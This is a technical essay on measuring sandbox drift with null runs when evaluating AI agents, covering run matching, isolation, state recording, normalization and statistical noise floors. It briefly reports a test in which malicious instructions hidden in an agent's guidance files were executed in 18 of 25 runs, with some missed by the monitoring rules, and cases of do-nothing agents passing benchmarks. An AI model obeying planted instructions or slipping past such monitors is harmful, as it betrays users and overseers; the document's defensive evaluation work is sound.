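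Starting two runs from the same snapshot doesn't guarantee that their uptimes match. If the snapshot contains only the disk, the sandbox has to boot, and the null run needs the same delay after booting as the agent's run. If the snapshot also contains memory, the sandbox resumes with its programs open and its old uptime, but its clock may be wrong, and overdue timers can fire as soon as the clock is corrected. A sandbox resumed a week after the snapshot may start with a burst of maintenance that wouldn't occur if it were resumed after an hour. Letting every run settle for a fixed time before recording its starting state helps, though the memory writes on idle Windows machines suggest that half an hour may not be enough.

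Matching the null run's duration to the agent's is difficult because the agent decides when it has finished, and a slow response from the model's provider can add minutes. The operator can fix the window for both runs at, for example, 60 minutes and let the sandbox idle if the agent finishes early. This idle period, or idle tail, also gives delayed effects time to appear. If the agent's run has to end when the agent does, the operator can record the sandbox's state at several points during the null run and use the one closest to the length of the agent's run.

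The null run and the agent run should use machines with the same number of processors and the same amount of memory, since some programs use these to decide how many worker processes to start and how large to make their caches. In Harbor, one configuration file per task sets the processors, memory, storage and internet access, as Harbor's *Task Structure* shows. A null run can reuse that file unchanged.

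The date of the null run matters most if the sandbox can reach the internet. The *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*, a project from the Kang Lab at the University of Illinois (UIUC) that looks for flaws in agent benchmarks, gives an example from OSWorld, where agents operate a desktop computer. Outside websites had changed since the benchmark's release, so an agent could do 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section correctly and still be marked as failing. A null run from last month has the same problem, because it recorded what the sandbox received from the internet at the time.

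Load can increase or decrease drift. A busy agent may slow maintenance jobs, and some schedulers postpone jobs until the computer is idle. A null run is idle nearly all the time, so more maintenance may happen during it than during the agent's run. A sham agent that reproduces the load corrects for this.

The recording software should also run both with and without the agent, using the same settings and at the same moments, because it can affect the sandbox. For example, a tool that reads every file to compute a checksum keeps the disk busy and may update the files' access times. Zeng and Yang regard a data collector as an intervention itself, and require it to pass checks for responsiveness and complete data before they use its output.

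### Order, timing and isolation

Suppose the operator makes all the agent runs on Monday and all the null runs on Tuesday. If a distributor publishes an update on Monday night, only the null runs will install it, and the agent will appear to prevent updates. Alternating between the two kinds of run spreads such changes across both.

Strict alternation can still fail if the background has a rhythm of its own. Imagine hour-long runs that start on the hour, agent runs at 9, 11 and 13 o'clock and null runs at 10, 12 and 14. A job that fires at 10:30 and every two hours after that will occur in every null run and no agent run. Tossing a coin within each pair to decide which run goes first removes the pattern. With ten pairs, the chance that the job still falls entirely on one side is

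2 × (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/512,

or about 0.2%. Comparing runs only within their own pair also removes slow changes from one day to the next. Statisticians call this blocking, and Zeng and Yang concluded from their ten readings that measurements on their laptop needed it at the level of whole sessions.

Running both members of a pair at the same time is better still, because they then share the date, the hour and the state of outside services. It is also practical, since Harbor runs trials in parallel and its documentation includes a command that starts 32 at once on a cloud provider's machines. An agent spends much of its time waiting for the model, so an operator can run far more trials than their own computer has processors.

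Simultaneous runs can affect one another. If both sandboxes share a host, a heavy computation by the agent can delay jobs in the null run. If they share a package cache, an update job in the null run can finish early because the agent has already downloaded the library it needs. Shared services are the most troublesome. If the agent sends a message to a mail server that both sandboxes use, the mail program in the null run may fetch the message as well. The new file then appears in both runs, so a real effect of the agent disappears from the comparison.

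If a fraction c of the agent's effect A leaks into the null run, and the background B is the same in both, the comparison gives

(B + A) − (B + cA) = (1 − c)A.

Each sandbox needs its own copy of any service that the agent can write to, and shared caches should be read-only and filled in advance. Otherwise, activity from other agents can leak into the null runs, and adding more runs does not help because the leak affects all of them. The operator can check the isolation by making some null runs next to a busy agent and others with no agent anywhere on the system. A consistent difference between the two groups means that something is leaking.

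### Reducing drift before measuring it

The operator can also remove some of the drift before measuring the rest. Many benchmark designers would like to remove all of it. UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1* requires that no data remain from earlier runs and that the setup not change over time. It gives a live website as the example of what to avoid.

Disabling timers is the simplest measure. Suppose that in the constructed example timers account for 70 of the 110 regular paths and 150 of the 200 occasional ones. Without them, the expected number of background changes falls from 114 to

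40 + 50 × 0.02 = 41,

and the standard deviation falls from about 2 to about 1. Smaller effects become detectable. But a sandbox without timers can no longer reveal whether the agent broke something that a timer would have started. If the agent damages the log-rotation settings, the logs don't rotate in its run, and they don't rotate in the null run either.

Freezing the clock removes differences in timestamps, but programs that wait for a timeout may wait forever, and build tools that compare file times may skip work they should do. A less disruptive option is to start the clock at the same date in every run and let it advance normally, so that scheduled jobs run at the same point each time. Encrypted connections can still fail if the chosen date is outside a website certificate's validity period.

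Fixing the random seed reduces variation in programs that accept one, but not in process timing or network replies. Disconnecting the sandbox from the network removes variation from those replies, package updates and changing web pages, but it also rules out tasks that need network access. Replaying recorded replies is a compromise, but it fails when the agent requests a page that is not in the recording.

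Deterministic containers remove the most variation. DetTrace, a research system for Linux, intercepts programs' requests to the operating system and replaces varying answers, such as the time or random data, with reproducible ones. It is designed to make everything computed inside the container depend only on the files present at the start. Live network replies don't meet that condition, and intercepting requests slows down programs that make many of them.

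A fully deterministic sandbox still changes on its own, but in the same way every time, so the operator still needs one null run. The agent's run is harder to make deterministic because the model's commands arrive from outside the sandbox at varying times. Process numbers and random values also shift, so the agent's run differs from the null run in many places that have little to do with what the agent did. Because the null runs are all identical, comparing them doesn't show how large these differences can get.

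An artificial sandbox may also change how its subject behaves. Malware can look up an internet address that does not exist and treat a successful reply as a sign that it is in an analysis system. A language model that checks the time twice and gets the same result has a similar clue. A reasonable compromise is to disable jobs that no plausible agent action would affect, such as firmware checks, and to keep log rotation, cleanup and backups, which an agent could damage. The operator must disable the same jobs in runs with and without the agent.

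### BareCloud, an early null run

*BareCloud* (Kirat, Vigna and Kruegel, 2014) described a malware-analysis system that used null runs as a filter. Some malicious programs look for signs of an analysis system and behave harmlessly if they find any. BareCloud ran each program on ordinary physical computers and on three systems based on virtual or emulated machines. A large difference in behavior suggested that the program was evading at least one of the analysis systems.

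The physical computers contained no monitoring software for malware to notice, so Kirat and colleagues had to rely on network traffic and a comparison of the disk before and after the run. The disk comparison mixed the malware's changes with those of Windows. Keeping only files with modification times inside the run would not reliably separate the two, because Windows also changes files during that time and malware often alters the system clock or the files' timestamps.

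One malware study used a "void" program that "does nothing other than stall infinitely". The researchers ran it on all the hosts of each analysis system, combined the recorded changes into one background profile per system, and removed that profile from the malware's results. Such a profile is a mask, a list of changes to ignore because null runs produce them too. Running the program on every host allows the profile to include changes that occur on only one computer, but each addition to the mask can also hide more of the malware's own changes.

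The component of their harness that started the malware received each program over the network once the computer was running. Placing the program on the disk and starting it during boot would have made the length of the run less exact, because boot times vary. Immediately after starting the malware, the component deleted itself and its traces.

Kirat and colleagues also tried to match conditions. All the systems had the same base software and identical simulated local networks. A scheduler started the same malware on every system at once, because the servers that malware contacts may answer differently an hour later. The researchers considered cutting off the outside network but decided against it because network activity is among the most important things to know about malware. They intercepted address lookups and outgoing mail, and gave identical answers to identical requests.

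The malware runs were synchronized, but the void profile was meant to be learned beforehand and reused. It would therefore not have contained background changes that first appeared later, such as those from a new update. Null runs done at the same time as the malware runs would have recorded these changes, but would have required more machines.

Kirat and colleagues admit that the filter may remove malicious operations that match the operating system's own. They argue that it is difficult to do harm using only operations that the system also performs, and that such operations reveal little about what makes a program malicious. The filter removes fewer malicious operations than a plain list of paths would, because each entry in a profile combines an object with an operation. If Windows normally modifies a log and malware deletes it, the filter should keep the deletion.

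Their defense is weaker for agents, because an agent with no malicious aim can do damage through ordinary operations, such as overwriting a package list or trimming a log that maintenance jobs also rewrite. In the constructed example, masking the 110 regular paths would hide any such damage to those files.

BareCloud flagged 5,835 of 110,005 recent malware samples as evasive. In an earlier test on 111 evasive and 119 ordinary samples, the same threshold produced no false alarms but found only 40.20% of the evasive ones. These figures are for the complete system, so they do not measure the void program's contribution separately.

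### Do-nothing agents that test the scoring

Benchmark designers also run agents that do nothing, but usually to check whether a test can be passed without any work. The best-known case is τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop. UIUC Kang Lab found that a do-nothing agent passed 38% of the airline tasks (19 of 50). In these tasks the correct response is to leave the records unchanged, for example by refusing a refund that the rules forbid. The grader compares the final database with the correct one, so an agent that never answers the customer also passes.

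The lab has since released a patch that stops a do-nothing agent from scoring that high. UIUC Kang Lab also reports that an agent that only printed the database's contents passed 40%. The lab's checklist now includes reporting the results of trivial agents, "e.g., one that does nothing". Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original version also lists known problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks.

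WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, similarly let an agent earn credit on an impossible task by answering "N/A" after hardly any exploration. ServiceNow's *Handling of Unachievable Tasks* describes a stricter version in which the agent must choose the specific status code that explains the failure.

The 38% reflects how the grader works and doesn't measure drift. Systems-analysis.ru's *τ-bench* explains that only the agent can change the original benchmark's records. A null run would therefore leave them unchanged, as in ThinkingBox.

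Harbor has a no-op agent for the same purpose. Its counterpart, the Oracle agent, copies a reference solution into the container and executes it. On a sound task, the Oracle should score 1.0 and the no-op agent 0.0, and *Harbor Benchmark Tasks*, a repository with two tasks, reports those scores. If the no-op agent scored 1.0, the untouched container would already be passing the tests.

Harbor's containers can drift, unlike τ-bench's records, but a no-op check is too short and saves too little to measure the drift. The agent returns at once, so background activity has no time to change the container. Harbor then copies in the tests and runs a script that normally installs its own dependencies, so a file listing made after grading includes the grader's changes. By default, Harbor saves mainly the score and the logs. Task designers can request more files, and Harbor's *Artifact Collection* shows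 the manifest that records whether each one was copied. The manifest covers only the requested paths, so it cannot reveal an unexpected change elsewhere. According to Harbor's *Results and Artifacts*, a failed copy does not stop the trial, so a file missing from the results may still exist in the container.

An external agent that waits could be used to measure drift with Harbor. Once the container has settled, the agent would record all files with their checksums, the running processes, and the relevant settings. It would then wait for as long as the real agent's run lasts and record the same information again before returning control to Harbor, so that the second record is made before the tests run. Both records can go into the log directory, which Harbor downloads to the host. For a database, a text export is easier to compare than the raw data files, and Harbor can run an export command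 before it stops the container.

The operator should also save the start time, the uptime, the machine type and the exact version of the container image, which are needed to check later whether two runs matched. The operator should take the same listings at the same two moments in the real agent's run. Harbor's list of planned features still includes better snapshots of a sandbox's state, so for now the operator has to write this part.

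## Recording files, processes and configuration so that runs can be compared

A usable record of a run needs more detail than a list of file names and more structure than a raw copy of the disk. An operator who compares only the file names at the end of two runs will find new and missing files but no edits. Comparing the disks sector by sector will reveal every edit, but among thousands of changed sectors that mean little on their own. What the record should contain differs for files, processes, settings and databases.

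### Files

For each file, the operator should record the full path, a hash of the contents, the size, the owner and permissions, and the times of last access and modification. LinuxSecurity lists further attributes that file-integrity tools can track, such as the number of links to a file and its access-control labels. The attributes catch different changes. A hash reveals a one-character edit that leaves the size unchanged, and the permissions reveal that the agent has made a private key readable to every user, which the hash doesn't show.

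Hashing only the files whose size or modification time has changed saves work, but it misses same-size edits by programs that reset the time afterward, so hashing every file is safer.

The simplest method is a directory scan, in which a program walks through the file system and records each file. The scan has to cover the whole system, not only the agent's project. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. Among the confirmed incidents and demonstrated attacks, 42% involved files or secrets outside the project directory. A version-control system such as Git is a poor substitute for a scan because it tracks only selected files inside one directory, skips those the user has told it to ignore, and keeps its history where the agent can delete it.

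If a scan takes three minutes, its last entry describes the sandbox three minutes later than its first, and a file that moves between directories during the scan can appear twice or not at all. The scanner also runs inside the sandbox, so an agent with administrator rights could tamper with it.

Containers offer a faster method. A container usually combines a read-only image with a writable layer on top, often using the Linux component OverlayFS. When a program changes a file from the image, OverlayFS copies the file into the writable layer, and when a program deletes one, OverlayFS leaves a marker there. Listing the writable layer therefore gives the changed files without reading the others. But the list can include files that match the image, because a file stays in the writable layer even if a program restores its original contents. Renamed files appear twice, as they do in plain file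 lists, and data volumes mounted from elsewhere are left out.

With a virtual machine, the operator can copy the disk from outside and compare the copies later. *Towards a standardised strategy to collect and distribute application software artifacts* (2021) contrasts such offline tools with Regshot, which compares snapshots on a running Windows system. An offline copy shows every file at the same instant, and nothing inside the sandbox can interfere with the comparison. But the copy lacks data that programs have not yet written to disk. Nelson (2016), in *Software signature derivation from sequential digital forensic analysis*, had to assume that Windows wrote its settings to disk steadily. Otherwise a change made during one step would have appeared only in the next snapshot, and Nelson would have attributed it to the wrong action.

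A good routine for a virtual machine is to write pending data to disk, take a snapshot, and scan the snapshot on the host. This combines the detail of a scan with the consistency of a snapshot. It doesn't show which program made a change, and neither did Nelson's disk images.

### A summary after every command

The upper layer of a container holds the combined result of all the agent's commands. To show what each command changed, Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a Linux file system that keeps an agent's changes in a separate store until the user accepts them. YoloFS writes each change to a journal, with a pointer to the file's previous version. After every command, it reads the entries added since the previous command and gives the agent a list of created, deleted, modified and renamed files. It records a rename as one journal entry, without copying the file.

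Zhong and colleagues tested the summaries on 11 small projects in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect. One "formatter" rewrote source files and deleted documentation. Some commands were short, readable scripts, and others were compiled programs without source code. Without YoloFS, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 let the damage happen in ten projects. In the other, it decompiled the program and asked the user before continuing.

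With YoloFS, the same agent recognized the damage and restored the earlier state in 8 of the 11 projects. In the other 3, it saw the changes and accepted them. One deployment script copied the source code to another folder and deleted the original, and the agent noted the deletion but took it for normal deployment behavior. YoloFS was still holding those changes back, so a user could have rejected them. These cases show that a reader can draw the wrong conclusion even from a complete list of changes. The agent received the summaries and the ability to undo commands together, so the test doesn't show how much the summaries alone contributed.

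YoloFS avoids most background drift because it records only programs that the agent's commands start. A maintenance job elsewhere on the machine writes directly to the underlying files, so its changes don't appear in the journal. This separation also limits the study of side effects, because the job keeps reading the old files until the user accepts the agent's changes and can't react to them before then.

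### Published counts from idle machines

The most detailed count of idle drift is for an old system, Windows XP. In *A Baseline for XP Boot Changes*, Livelsberger (2010) installed XP on a computer without a network connection, then ran five cycles of booting it, leaving it idle for two minutes, shutting it down and copying the disk. Each cycle changed the contents of 40 to 45 files, and 39 files changed in all five. The constructed example has the same pattern of many regular changes and a few occasional ones.

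The choice of unit makes a large difference. On average, almost 13,900 disk sectors (about 6.9 megabytes) changed per cycle. But 95% of the changes to file contents were in the paging file, which Windows uses as an extension of memory, and in one part of the registry, the database where Windows stores its settings. A count of sectors would mostly have measured memory use. The file count also depends on the counting rules. Livelsberger's conference abstract gives the same range of changed sectors but only 32 to 36 changed files, with a core of 31.

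Timestamps changed less regularly than contents. In one of the five cycles, the access times of 497 directory entries changed, and in the other four none did. Stopping after two cycles could easily have missed this. Windows also created some temporary files and deleted them before shutting down, so comparing file lists would not have shown them.

These figures are higher than two idle minutes alone would produce because each cycle includes a boot and a shutdown. A measurement on a newer system, Windows 10, includes changes caused by someone using the computer. *Towards the Leveraging of Data Deduplication* (2016) reports that 30 minutes of ordinary internet use modified 550 files, or 0.5% of the total.

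Nelson left virtual machines idle for hours to days to learn which registry entries appeared without any user activity, and called these entries passive noise. Nelson also opened built-in programs such as Notepad and Calculator to collect active noise, the traces that Windows leaves whenever any program runs. The idle machines were effectively null runs, and opening Notepad served much the same purpose as running a sham agent. Nelson compiled the results into lists of entries to ignore.

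Comparable counts for idle Linux servers are hard to find, and none turned up for containers or agent sandboxes. The Windows XP figures are no substitute, so operators have to measure the drift in their own sandboxes.

### Processes

A process list shows what is running at one moment. It works well for services, such as checking that a web server is still up at the end of a run, but it misses most short commands. If the operator takes a list every T seconds and a program runs for d seconds, with d shorter than T, the chance that the program appears in a list is d/T. For a command that takes 0.2 seconds and a list every 10 seconds, that is 2%. If an agent runs 300 such commands, about six will appear in the lists.

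An event log records every program as it starts. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs an agent in a small virtual machine and logs the system calls, or requests to the operating-system kernel, made by the agent and every process it starts. In one run, the agent's transcript contained a single piece of code for checking references. The event log showed that this code connected to Crossref, a bibliographic service, 35 times to look up seven titles.

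Event logs also record reads, which usually leave no trace in a state diff. This matters for safety because 17% of the harmful operations that Zhong and colleagues counted were leaks of secrets.

Comparing two logs line by line fails because process numbers and their order change from run to run. Bühler and colleagues therefore discard the process numbers and count how often each run used each command, file and network host. They convert the counts into proportions and, for each of the three types of resource, calculate the similarity of runs a and b as

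sim(a, b) = Σ_r min(p_a(r), p_b(r)) / Σ_r max(p_a(r), p_b(r)),

where p_a(r) is the share of resource r in run a. If one run contacts Crossref 10 times and another service twice, and a second run contacts them 20 times and 4 times, the similarity is 1. Using proportions makes runs of different lengths comparable, but it also hides volume. A run that contacts one host a thousand times looks identical to a run that contacts it once. For measuring an agent's effects, the operator should keep the plain counts as well.

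To compare runs, AgentSpy records only activity from the agent's user account and the agent's descendant processes. That log would be almost empty in a null run, so the operator has to log every process on the machine to record background activity. AgentSpy also keeps the log manageable by leaving out frequent calls that don't name a file, host or program. The log shows that a program opened a file for writing, but not what it wrote, so the operator still needs the file hashes.

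A security test by Bühler and colleagues illustrates why an event log isn't enough. They hid malicious instructions in an agent's guidance files, and the agent carried them out in 18 of 25 runs. AgentSpy's rules flagged 14 of those runs. In the other 4, a script added an attacker's address to the project's Git settings, which the rules missed because they allowed any write inside the project. A comparison of the Git settings before and after would have shown the new address.

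### Whether recording slows the agent

Bühler and colleagues also tested whether their recording tools made agents slower. They chose 12 combinations of model and task and ran each ten times with the tools and ten times without. None of the 12 comparisons showed a significant difference, and the lowest p-value was 0.16. The median time was shorter with recording in 8 of the comparisons. The researchers attribute this to variation between runs, since the tools use processor time and cannot speed an agent up.

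That variation was large. The standard deviation of the running time was between 7% and 85% of the median, so ten runs could reveal only large effects. Bühler and colleagues calculated that detecting the differences they observed would take between 30 and 18,200 runs per condition, depending on the task. A standard approximation explains these numbers. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs about

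n ≈ 15.7 / d²

runs, where d is the difference divided by the standard deviation. With n = 10, d is about 1.25. If running times vary by 40% of the average, ten runs per condition will reliably detect only a slowdown of about 50%. Detecting a slowdown of 10% would take about 250 runs per condition.

The result therefore rules out a drastic slowdown but not a moderate one. Operators who need a tighter limit on the slowdown can time a sham agent with and without recording, which removes the variation caused by the model. The experiment measured only time, not the changes that recording makes to the sandbox.

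### Settings in files and settings in use

A hash shows that a configuration file changed, but not what changed in it. Parsing the file into names and values makes it possible to record the specific change, such as "the maximum upload size went from 10 to 100 megabytes". Parsing also removes differences in comments and spacing.

Parsed files still don't show the settings in use. A web server usually keeps its old settings until someone reloads it, and an agent can change a firewall rule in memory without changing any file. The operator should therefore also query the running system for its enabled and active services, timers, user accounts and groups, and installed packages with their versions. Each process has its own environment variables, so a list taken from the recording program's shell may differ from the web server's.

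The Windows registry also has to be parsed because its files change even without an agent. Twenty-two of the files that changed on Livelsberger's idle machine belonged to it. An operator who ignored those files for that reason would miss almost every Windows setting that the agent altered.

Parsing can fail, as it did when Nelson's tools could not process 18 of the 2,346 registry files in the training data. If the recorder treats an unreadable file as empty, the comparison will show thousands of deleted settings. The record should contain an explicit error instead.

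### Database rows

Database housekeeping rewrites files even when the data stay the same, so the operator should export the rows and compare those. In their study of OpenClaw, Gruber and Hilgert similarly checked the contents of the assistant's database and transcripts against what they had typed in.

*Agent-Diff* uses row comparison as a test. Each of its 224 tasks has a "state-diff contract" that lists the changes a correct run must produce. Each item specifies a table, the type of change (an added, deleted or updated row), conditions on the row's fields, and the number of rows that should match. In one task, the agent must find two copies of a text file about Argentina's 2001 economic crisis, delete the misfiled copy, and tag the other. A contract for this task could require one deleted file and one added tag.

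The contract also requires every change in the database to either match an item or affect only fields on an explicit list of exceptions. Any other change counts as a side effect, and the agent scores zero for the task even if it did everything else correctly. The exceptions are for fields that vary by themselves, such as "updated_at", which holds the time of a row's last update. Ignoring one field is much safer than ignoring the whole row, because other changes to the row, such as a new file name, still count. The rule misses only cases where the agent updates a row without changing any other field, or tampers with the ignored field itself.

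The developers say that starting every run from the same state ensures that the diff "reflects only the actions of the evaluated agent". This is enough only because the benchmark's simplified copies of Slack, Google Calendar and other services do not change on their own.

*Agent-Diff* compares the start and end of one run, so it can match rows by their identifying key. Comparing an agent run with a null run is harder if the database numbers its rows automatically. Suppose the last row at the start is number 500, and a background job adds one entry during each run. In the null run, that entry is row 501. If the agent adds an order first, the order becomes row 501 and the background entry becomes row 502. Matching by number would make row 501 look changed and row 502 look new, although the only real difference is the order. The operator has to match such rows by contents that stay the same,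 such as a customer's email address or the name of the job.

### Cleaning the records

Row numbers are one of many values that differ between runs without meaning anything. Normalization replaces such values with fixed placeholders before the comparison:

| What varies | Raw entry | Cleaned entry | What the rule may hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random file name | `/tmp/build-x7Kq2m/out.log` | `/tmp/build-RANDOM/out.log` | Extra files of the same kind, unless the count is kept |
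| Process number | `worker.pid` contains `4182` | `worker.pid` contains `PID of worker` | A restart of the program |
| Timestamp inside a file | `last_check=2026-12-05T10:14:07` | `last_check=TIME` | A false date written by the agent |
| Appended log | New hash for the whole file | Old text intact, 12 lines added | Nothing, if the new lines are compared too |
| Reordered records | `beta, alpha` | `alpha, beta` | A change of order that matters |

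Logs take the most work to compare. The recorder first checks that the new file begins with the old text, to detect whether earlier lines were edited or deleted. It then normalizes the timestamps and process numbers in the added lines before comparing those lines. If the log has been rotated, the recorder looks for the old text under the file's new name. Sorting records before comparison is safe for a list of installed packages but not for firewall rules, because the first matching rule often decides what happens.

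Too little cleaning inflates the measured drift. Suppose a background job leaves 30 temporary files with random names in every run. A comparison of two null runs then lists 60 differences, 30 from each side, although both runs did the same thing. More runs don't help, because after 20 null runs the operator has a list of 600 names, none of which will match the names in the next run. If the operator replaces the random part of each name with a fixed placeholder, the 60 differences disappear. If the operator also keeps the count, a run with 31 such files still stands out.

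This effect can be large. Nelson compared the names of all registry settings on the 32-bit and 64-bit versions of Windows 7, each of which had more than 475,000. Only 63 names matched, because nearly every full name began with an identifier that differed between the two versions. After Nelson replaced the identifiers with common labels, 315,247 names matched. Even after normalization, two separately prepared Windows XP machines had almost 14,000 setting names that appeared on only one of them, which is a good reason to start all runs from one snapshot.

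Noise that isn't removed can also lead to false accusations. Nelson derived each program's signature from the registry entries that appeared when someone installed and ran the program. An early signature for Invisible Secrets, a program for hiding messages inside other files, included entries for the position of the Notepad window, so it matched a computer whose user had opened Notepad but had never installed Invisible Secrets.

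Too much cleaning hides what the agent did. Suppose the agent changes a backup setting from `retention_days=30` to `retention_days=3`, so the system deletes backups after three days. If a cleaning rule replaces every number with a placeholder, both versions become `retention_days=NUMBER` and the change is lost. The change stays visible if the rule replaces only complete timestamps.

Ignoring whole directories has the same effect on a larger scale. ElcomSoft's *Investigating Windows File System Artifacts Under C:\Windows* recommends excluding the system's temporary files by default, because they change constantly, but keeping them when a case involves them. Agent runs often involve them, since agents tend to put helper scripts in temporary directories.

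Nelson's results show a similar trade-off. Signatures that required a setting's whole name to match gave the fewest false alarms on average but missed the most installed programs. Signatures built from fragments of the names usually found more programs but raised more false alarms.

Before using a set of rules, an operator can check whether it leaves in meaningless differences and whether it hides real changes. Comparing cleaned null runs with each other shows which meaningless differences remain. For the second check, the operator can run a script that makes, for example, 20 known changes, such as shortening a retention period, adding an account, deleting a log line and putting a script in the temporary directory. If only 17 of them appear in the cleaned comparison, the rules are hiding the other three, and the operator can look up which rule removed each one. The operator should also keep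 the raw records, so that a corrected rule can be applied to old runs without repeating them.

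## How many null runs set a noise floor

Two null runs are enough to show that a sandbox changes on its own, but not how much those changes vary. The number of runs an operator needs depends on the question. Nineteen can be enough to judge whether an agent's run changed an unusually large number of paths, but finding nearly every file that background activity occasionally changes can take hundreds. Both cases can be worked out for the constructed example, in which 110 paths change in every null run and 200 others each change with probability 0.02.

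### Files that rarely change

Suppose the background changes a certain file with probability p in each null run. If the runs are independent, the chance that none of n runs shows the change is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a file changes on its own with probability p = 0.05 per run, a set of 20 null runs has a 36% chance of missing the change. An operator who then found the file changed after an agent's run would probably blame the agent. With 59 null runs, the chance of missing it falls to 5%. Rarer changes need more runs to keep the risk at 5%. The number is n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), rounded up, which is 149 for p = 0.02 and 299 for p = 0.01.

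The same formula also gives an upper bound on p. If a file changed in none of n null runs, the operator can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, where 3 is −ln 0.05 rounded. Twenty null runs without a change rule out only values of p above about 15% (13.9% by the exact formula). A file that changes on its own in one run out of eight could still stay unchanged in all twenty.

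These numbers apply to one file chosen in advance. The constructed example has 200 paths that change only occasionally. After 149 null runs, each still has a 5% chance of never having changed, so about ten remain unseen. Seeing all 200 change at least once, with 95% confidence, would take 410 runs.

### The highest total among the null runs

Judging whether the total number of changed paths is too high to be background drift takes fewer runs. The operator can compare the agent run's total with the highest total among n null runs. If the agent had no effect, its run would be like one more null run, and each of the n + 1 runs would be equally likely to have the highest total. The chance that the agent's total exceeds all the others is then 1/(n + 1), or less if totals can tie. With 19 null runs, the test gives a false alarm at most 5% of the time, whatever the distribution of the totals.

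That 5% is an average over all the sets of 19 null runs that the operator might have collected. Some sets happen to have a low maximum, and an operator who compares 100 agent runs with such a set will get too many false alarms. To limit this risk, the operator can ask for 95% confidence that the maximum is at least as high as 95% of all possible null-run totals. The maximum falls short only if all n runs come from the lower 95%, which has probability 0.95ⁿ. In general, to cover a share γ of runs with confidence β, n must satisfy

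1 − γⁿ ≥ β.

This is Wilks's formula, named after the statistician who introduced the method in 1941. For γ = β = 0.95, the smallest n is 59. A file with p = 0.05 needs the same number of runs, because in both cases at least one run has to show something that happens 5% of the time.

Blatman, Delage and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination*, apply the formula to nuclear waste, where measurements are scarce because testing one drum for hydrogen can take more than a month. They give the confidence for several sample sizes, including 10, 30 and 59. The other values below follow from the same formula:

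| Null runs | Chance that one more null run exceeds the maximum | Confidence that the maximum covers 95% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 14% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 40% |
| 19 | 5.0% | 62% |
| 30 | 3.2% | 78% |
| 59 | 1.7% | 95% |

However, a maximum is an unstable limit. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (Pál and Makai, 2013) criticizes the use of 59 runs in nuclear safety because a second series of 59 has a 50% chance of producing a higher maximum. Pál and Makai simulated 1,001 such series from one skewed distribution, where the value the maxima were meant to cover was about 28. The first maximum was about 45, and the other 1,000 ranged from 22 to 132. The method still worked as intended, since 940 of those 1,000 maxima were above 28, but two operators with identical sandboxes could set very different limits.

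The maximum of 59 runs also tends to overestimate the 95th percentile, which makes an agent's small effects harder to detect. *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* (Hallee and Metzroth, 2017) reports a test in which the true 95th percentile was 1.645 and the method gave 2.313, about 41% more. In the constructed example the overestimate is small, because the highest of 59 totals is usually between 118 and 120 and the true 95th percentile is 117.

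Using the second-highest total gives a steadier limit, but it takes 93 runs to reach the same coverage and confidence. Pál and Makai prefer to fix the limit in advance and count how many runs stay below it. By their approximate formula, 99 of 100 runs must stay below the limit to show, with 95% confidence, that at least 95% of all runs would. An operator could use this method if a project has already decided, for example, that 130 changed paths are acceptable.

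### The limit of blank

Laboratory chemists have a similar problem. An instrument often reports a small signal even for a blank, a sample that contains none of the substance under test. Measuring blanks repeatedly serves the same purpose as repeating null runs. Armbruster and Pry (2008), in *Limit of Blank, Limit of Detection and Limit of Quantitation*, explain the standard formula:

limit of blank = mean of the blanks + 1.645 × standard deviation of the blanks.

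If the signals follow a normal distribution, 95% of blanks fall below this limit. In the constructed example, the mean is 114 and the standard deviation is 1.98, so the limit is about 117, and 4.9% of null runs exceed it.

Now suppose an agent changes three files that the background never touches. The expected total rises to 117, but the run exceeds the limit only if at least five occasional paths also change. That happens 37% of the time, so comparing the count with the limit fails to detect the agent's changes in 63% of runs. More null runs would locate the limit more precisely but would not lower it, because the total of a single run would still vary by about 2. SafeLife's side-effect score, by contrast, averages over many states.

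Armbruster and Pry quote an old criticism of limits calculated from blanks alone, that such a limit "defines only the ability to measure nothing". Chemists therefore also measure samples with a small, known amount of the substance and calculate

limit of detection = limit of blank + 1.645 × standard deviation of the low-concentration samples.

For a sandbox, the equivalent is a null run in which a script changes a known number of files. If these runs vary as much as ordinary null runs, the limit of detection is about 120.5 paths, or 6.5 above the background mean. An agent that changes six files exceeds the limit of blank in 91% of runs, and one that changes seven exceeds it in 98%.

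Armbruster and Pry give 60 as a practical number of blanks for a manufacturer setting a limit and 20 for a laboratory checking one. Small numbers are risky because the standard deviation is itself an estimate. Laboratories sometimes make a small correction for this. In *PrecivityAD2™ Blood Test*, a validation of a blood test used in Alzheimer's diagnosis, the researchers measured 36 blanks and replaced 1.645 with

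1.645 / (1 − 1/(4(n − 1))).

For 20 blanks the factor becomes 1.667. This corrects for the fact that small samples tend to underestimate the standard deviation, but not for the chance that a particular sample is far off. The k-factor method that Blatman and colleagues describe also accounts for that chance. It gives a factor of about 2.40 for 20 runs and 2.02 for 60, for 95% confidence that the limit covers 95% of runs. With 20 null runs and the example's mean and standard deviation, the limit would rise from 117 to about 119.

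Both factors assume a normal distribution, but background drift can be far from normal. Suppose 29 of 30 null runs change exactly 114 paths, and in the other a package update changes 900 more. The mean is then 144 and the standard deviation 164, so the limit of blank is about 414. An agent could change 200 additional files without exceeding it. Larger samples did not help in a simulation with skewed data by Blatman and colleagues, where the normal approximation understated the risk of exceeding a threshold in 68% of samples of 10 and 71% of samples of 30.

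When blanks don't follow a normal distribution, laboratories can sort the results and use the one at position 0.95n + 0.5 as the limit. *Analytical performance of reagent for assaying tau protein in human plasma* applies this rule to 60 blanks and averages the 57th and 58th values. In the package-update example, the limit is the 29th of 30 totals, which is 114. This limit reflects ordinary runs, so any run with a package update will exceed it and need a closer look.

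### Background paths that no null run has shown yet

Comparing paths instead of totals makes the agent's three files visible, since they changed in no null run. But the list of such paths will also include background changes that the null runs happened to miss. In the constructed example, the expected number of these in the next run is

200 × 0.02 × 0.98ⁿ = 4 × 0.98ⁿ.

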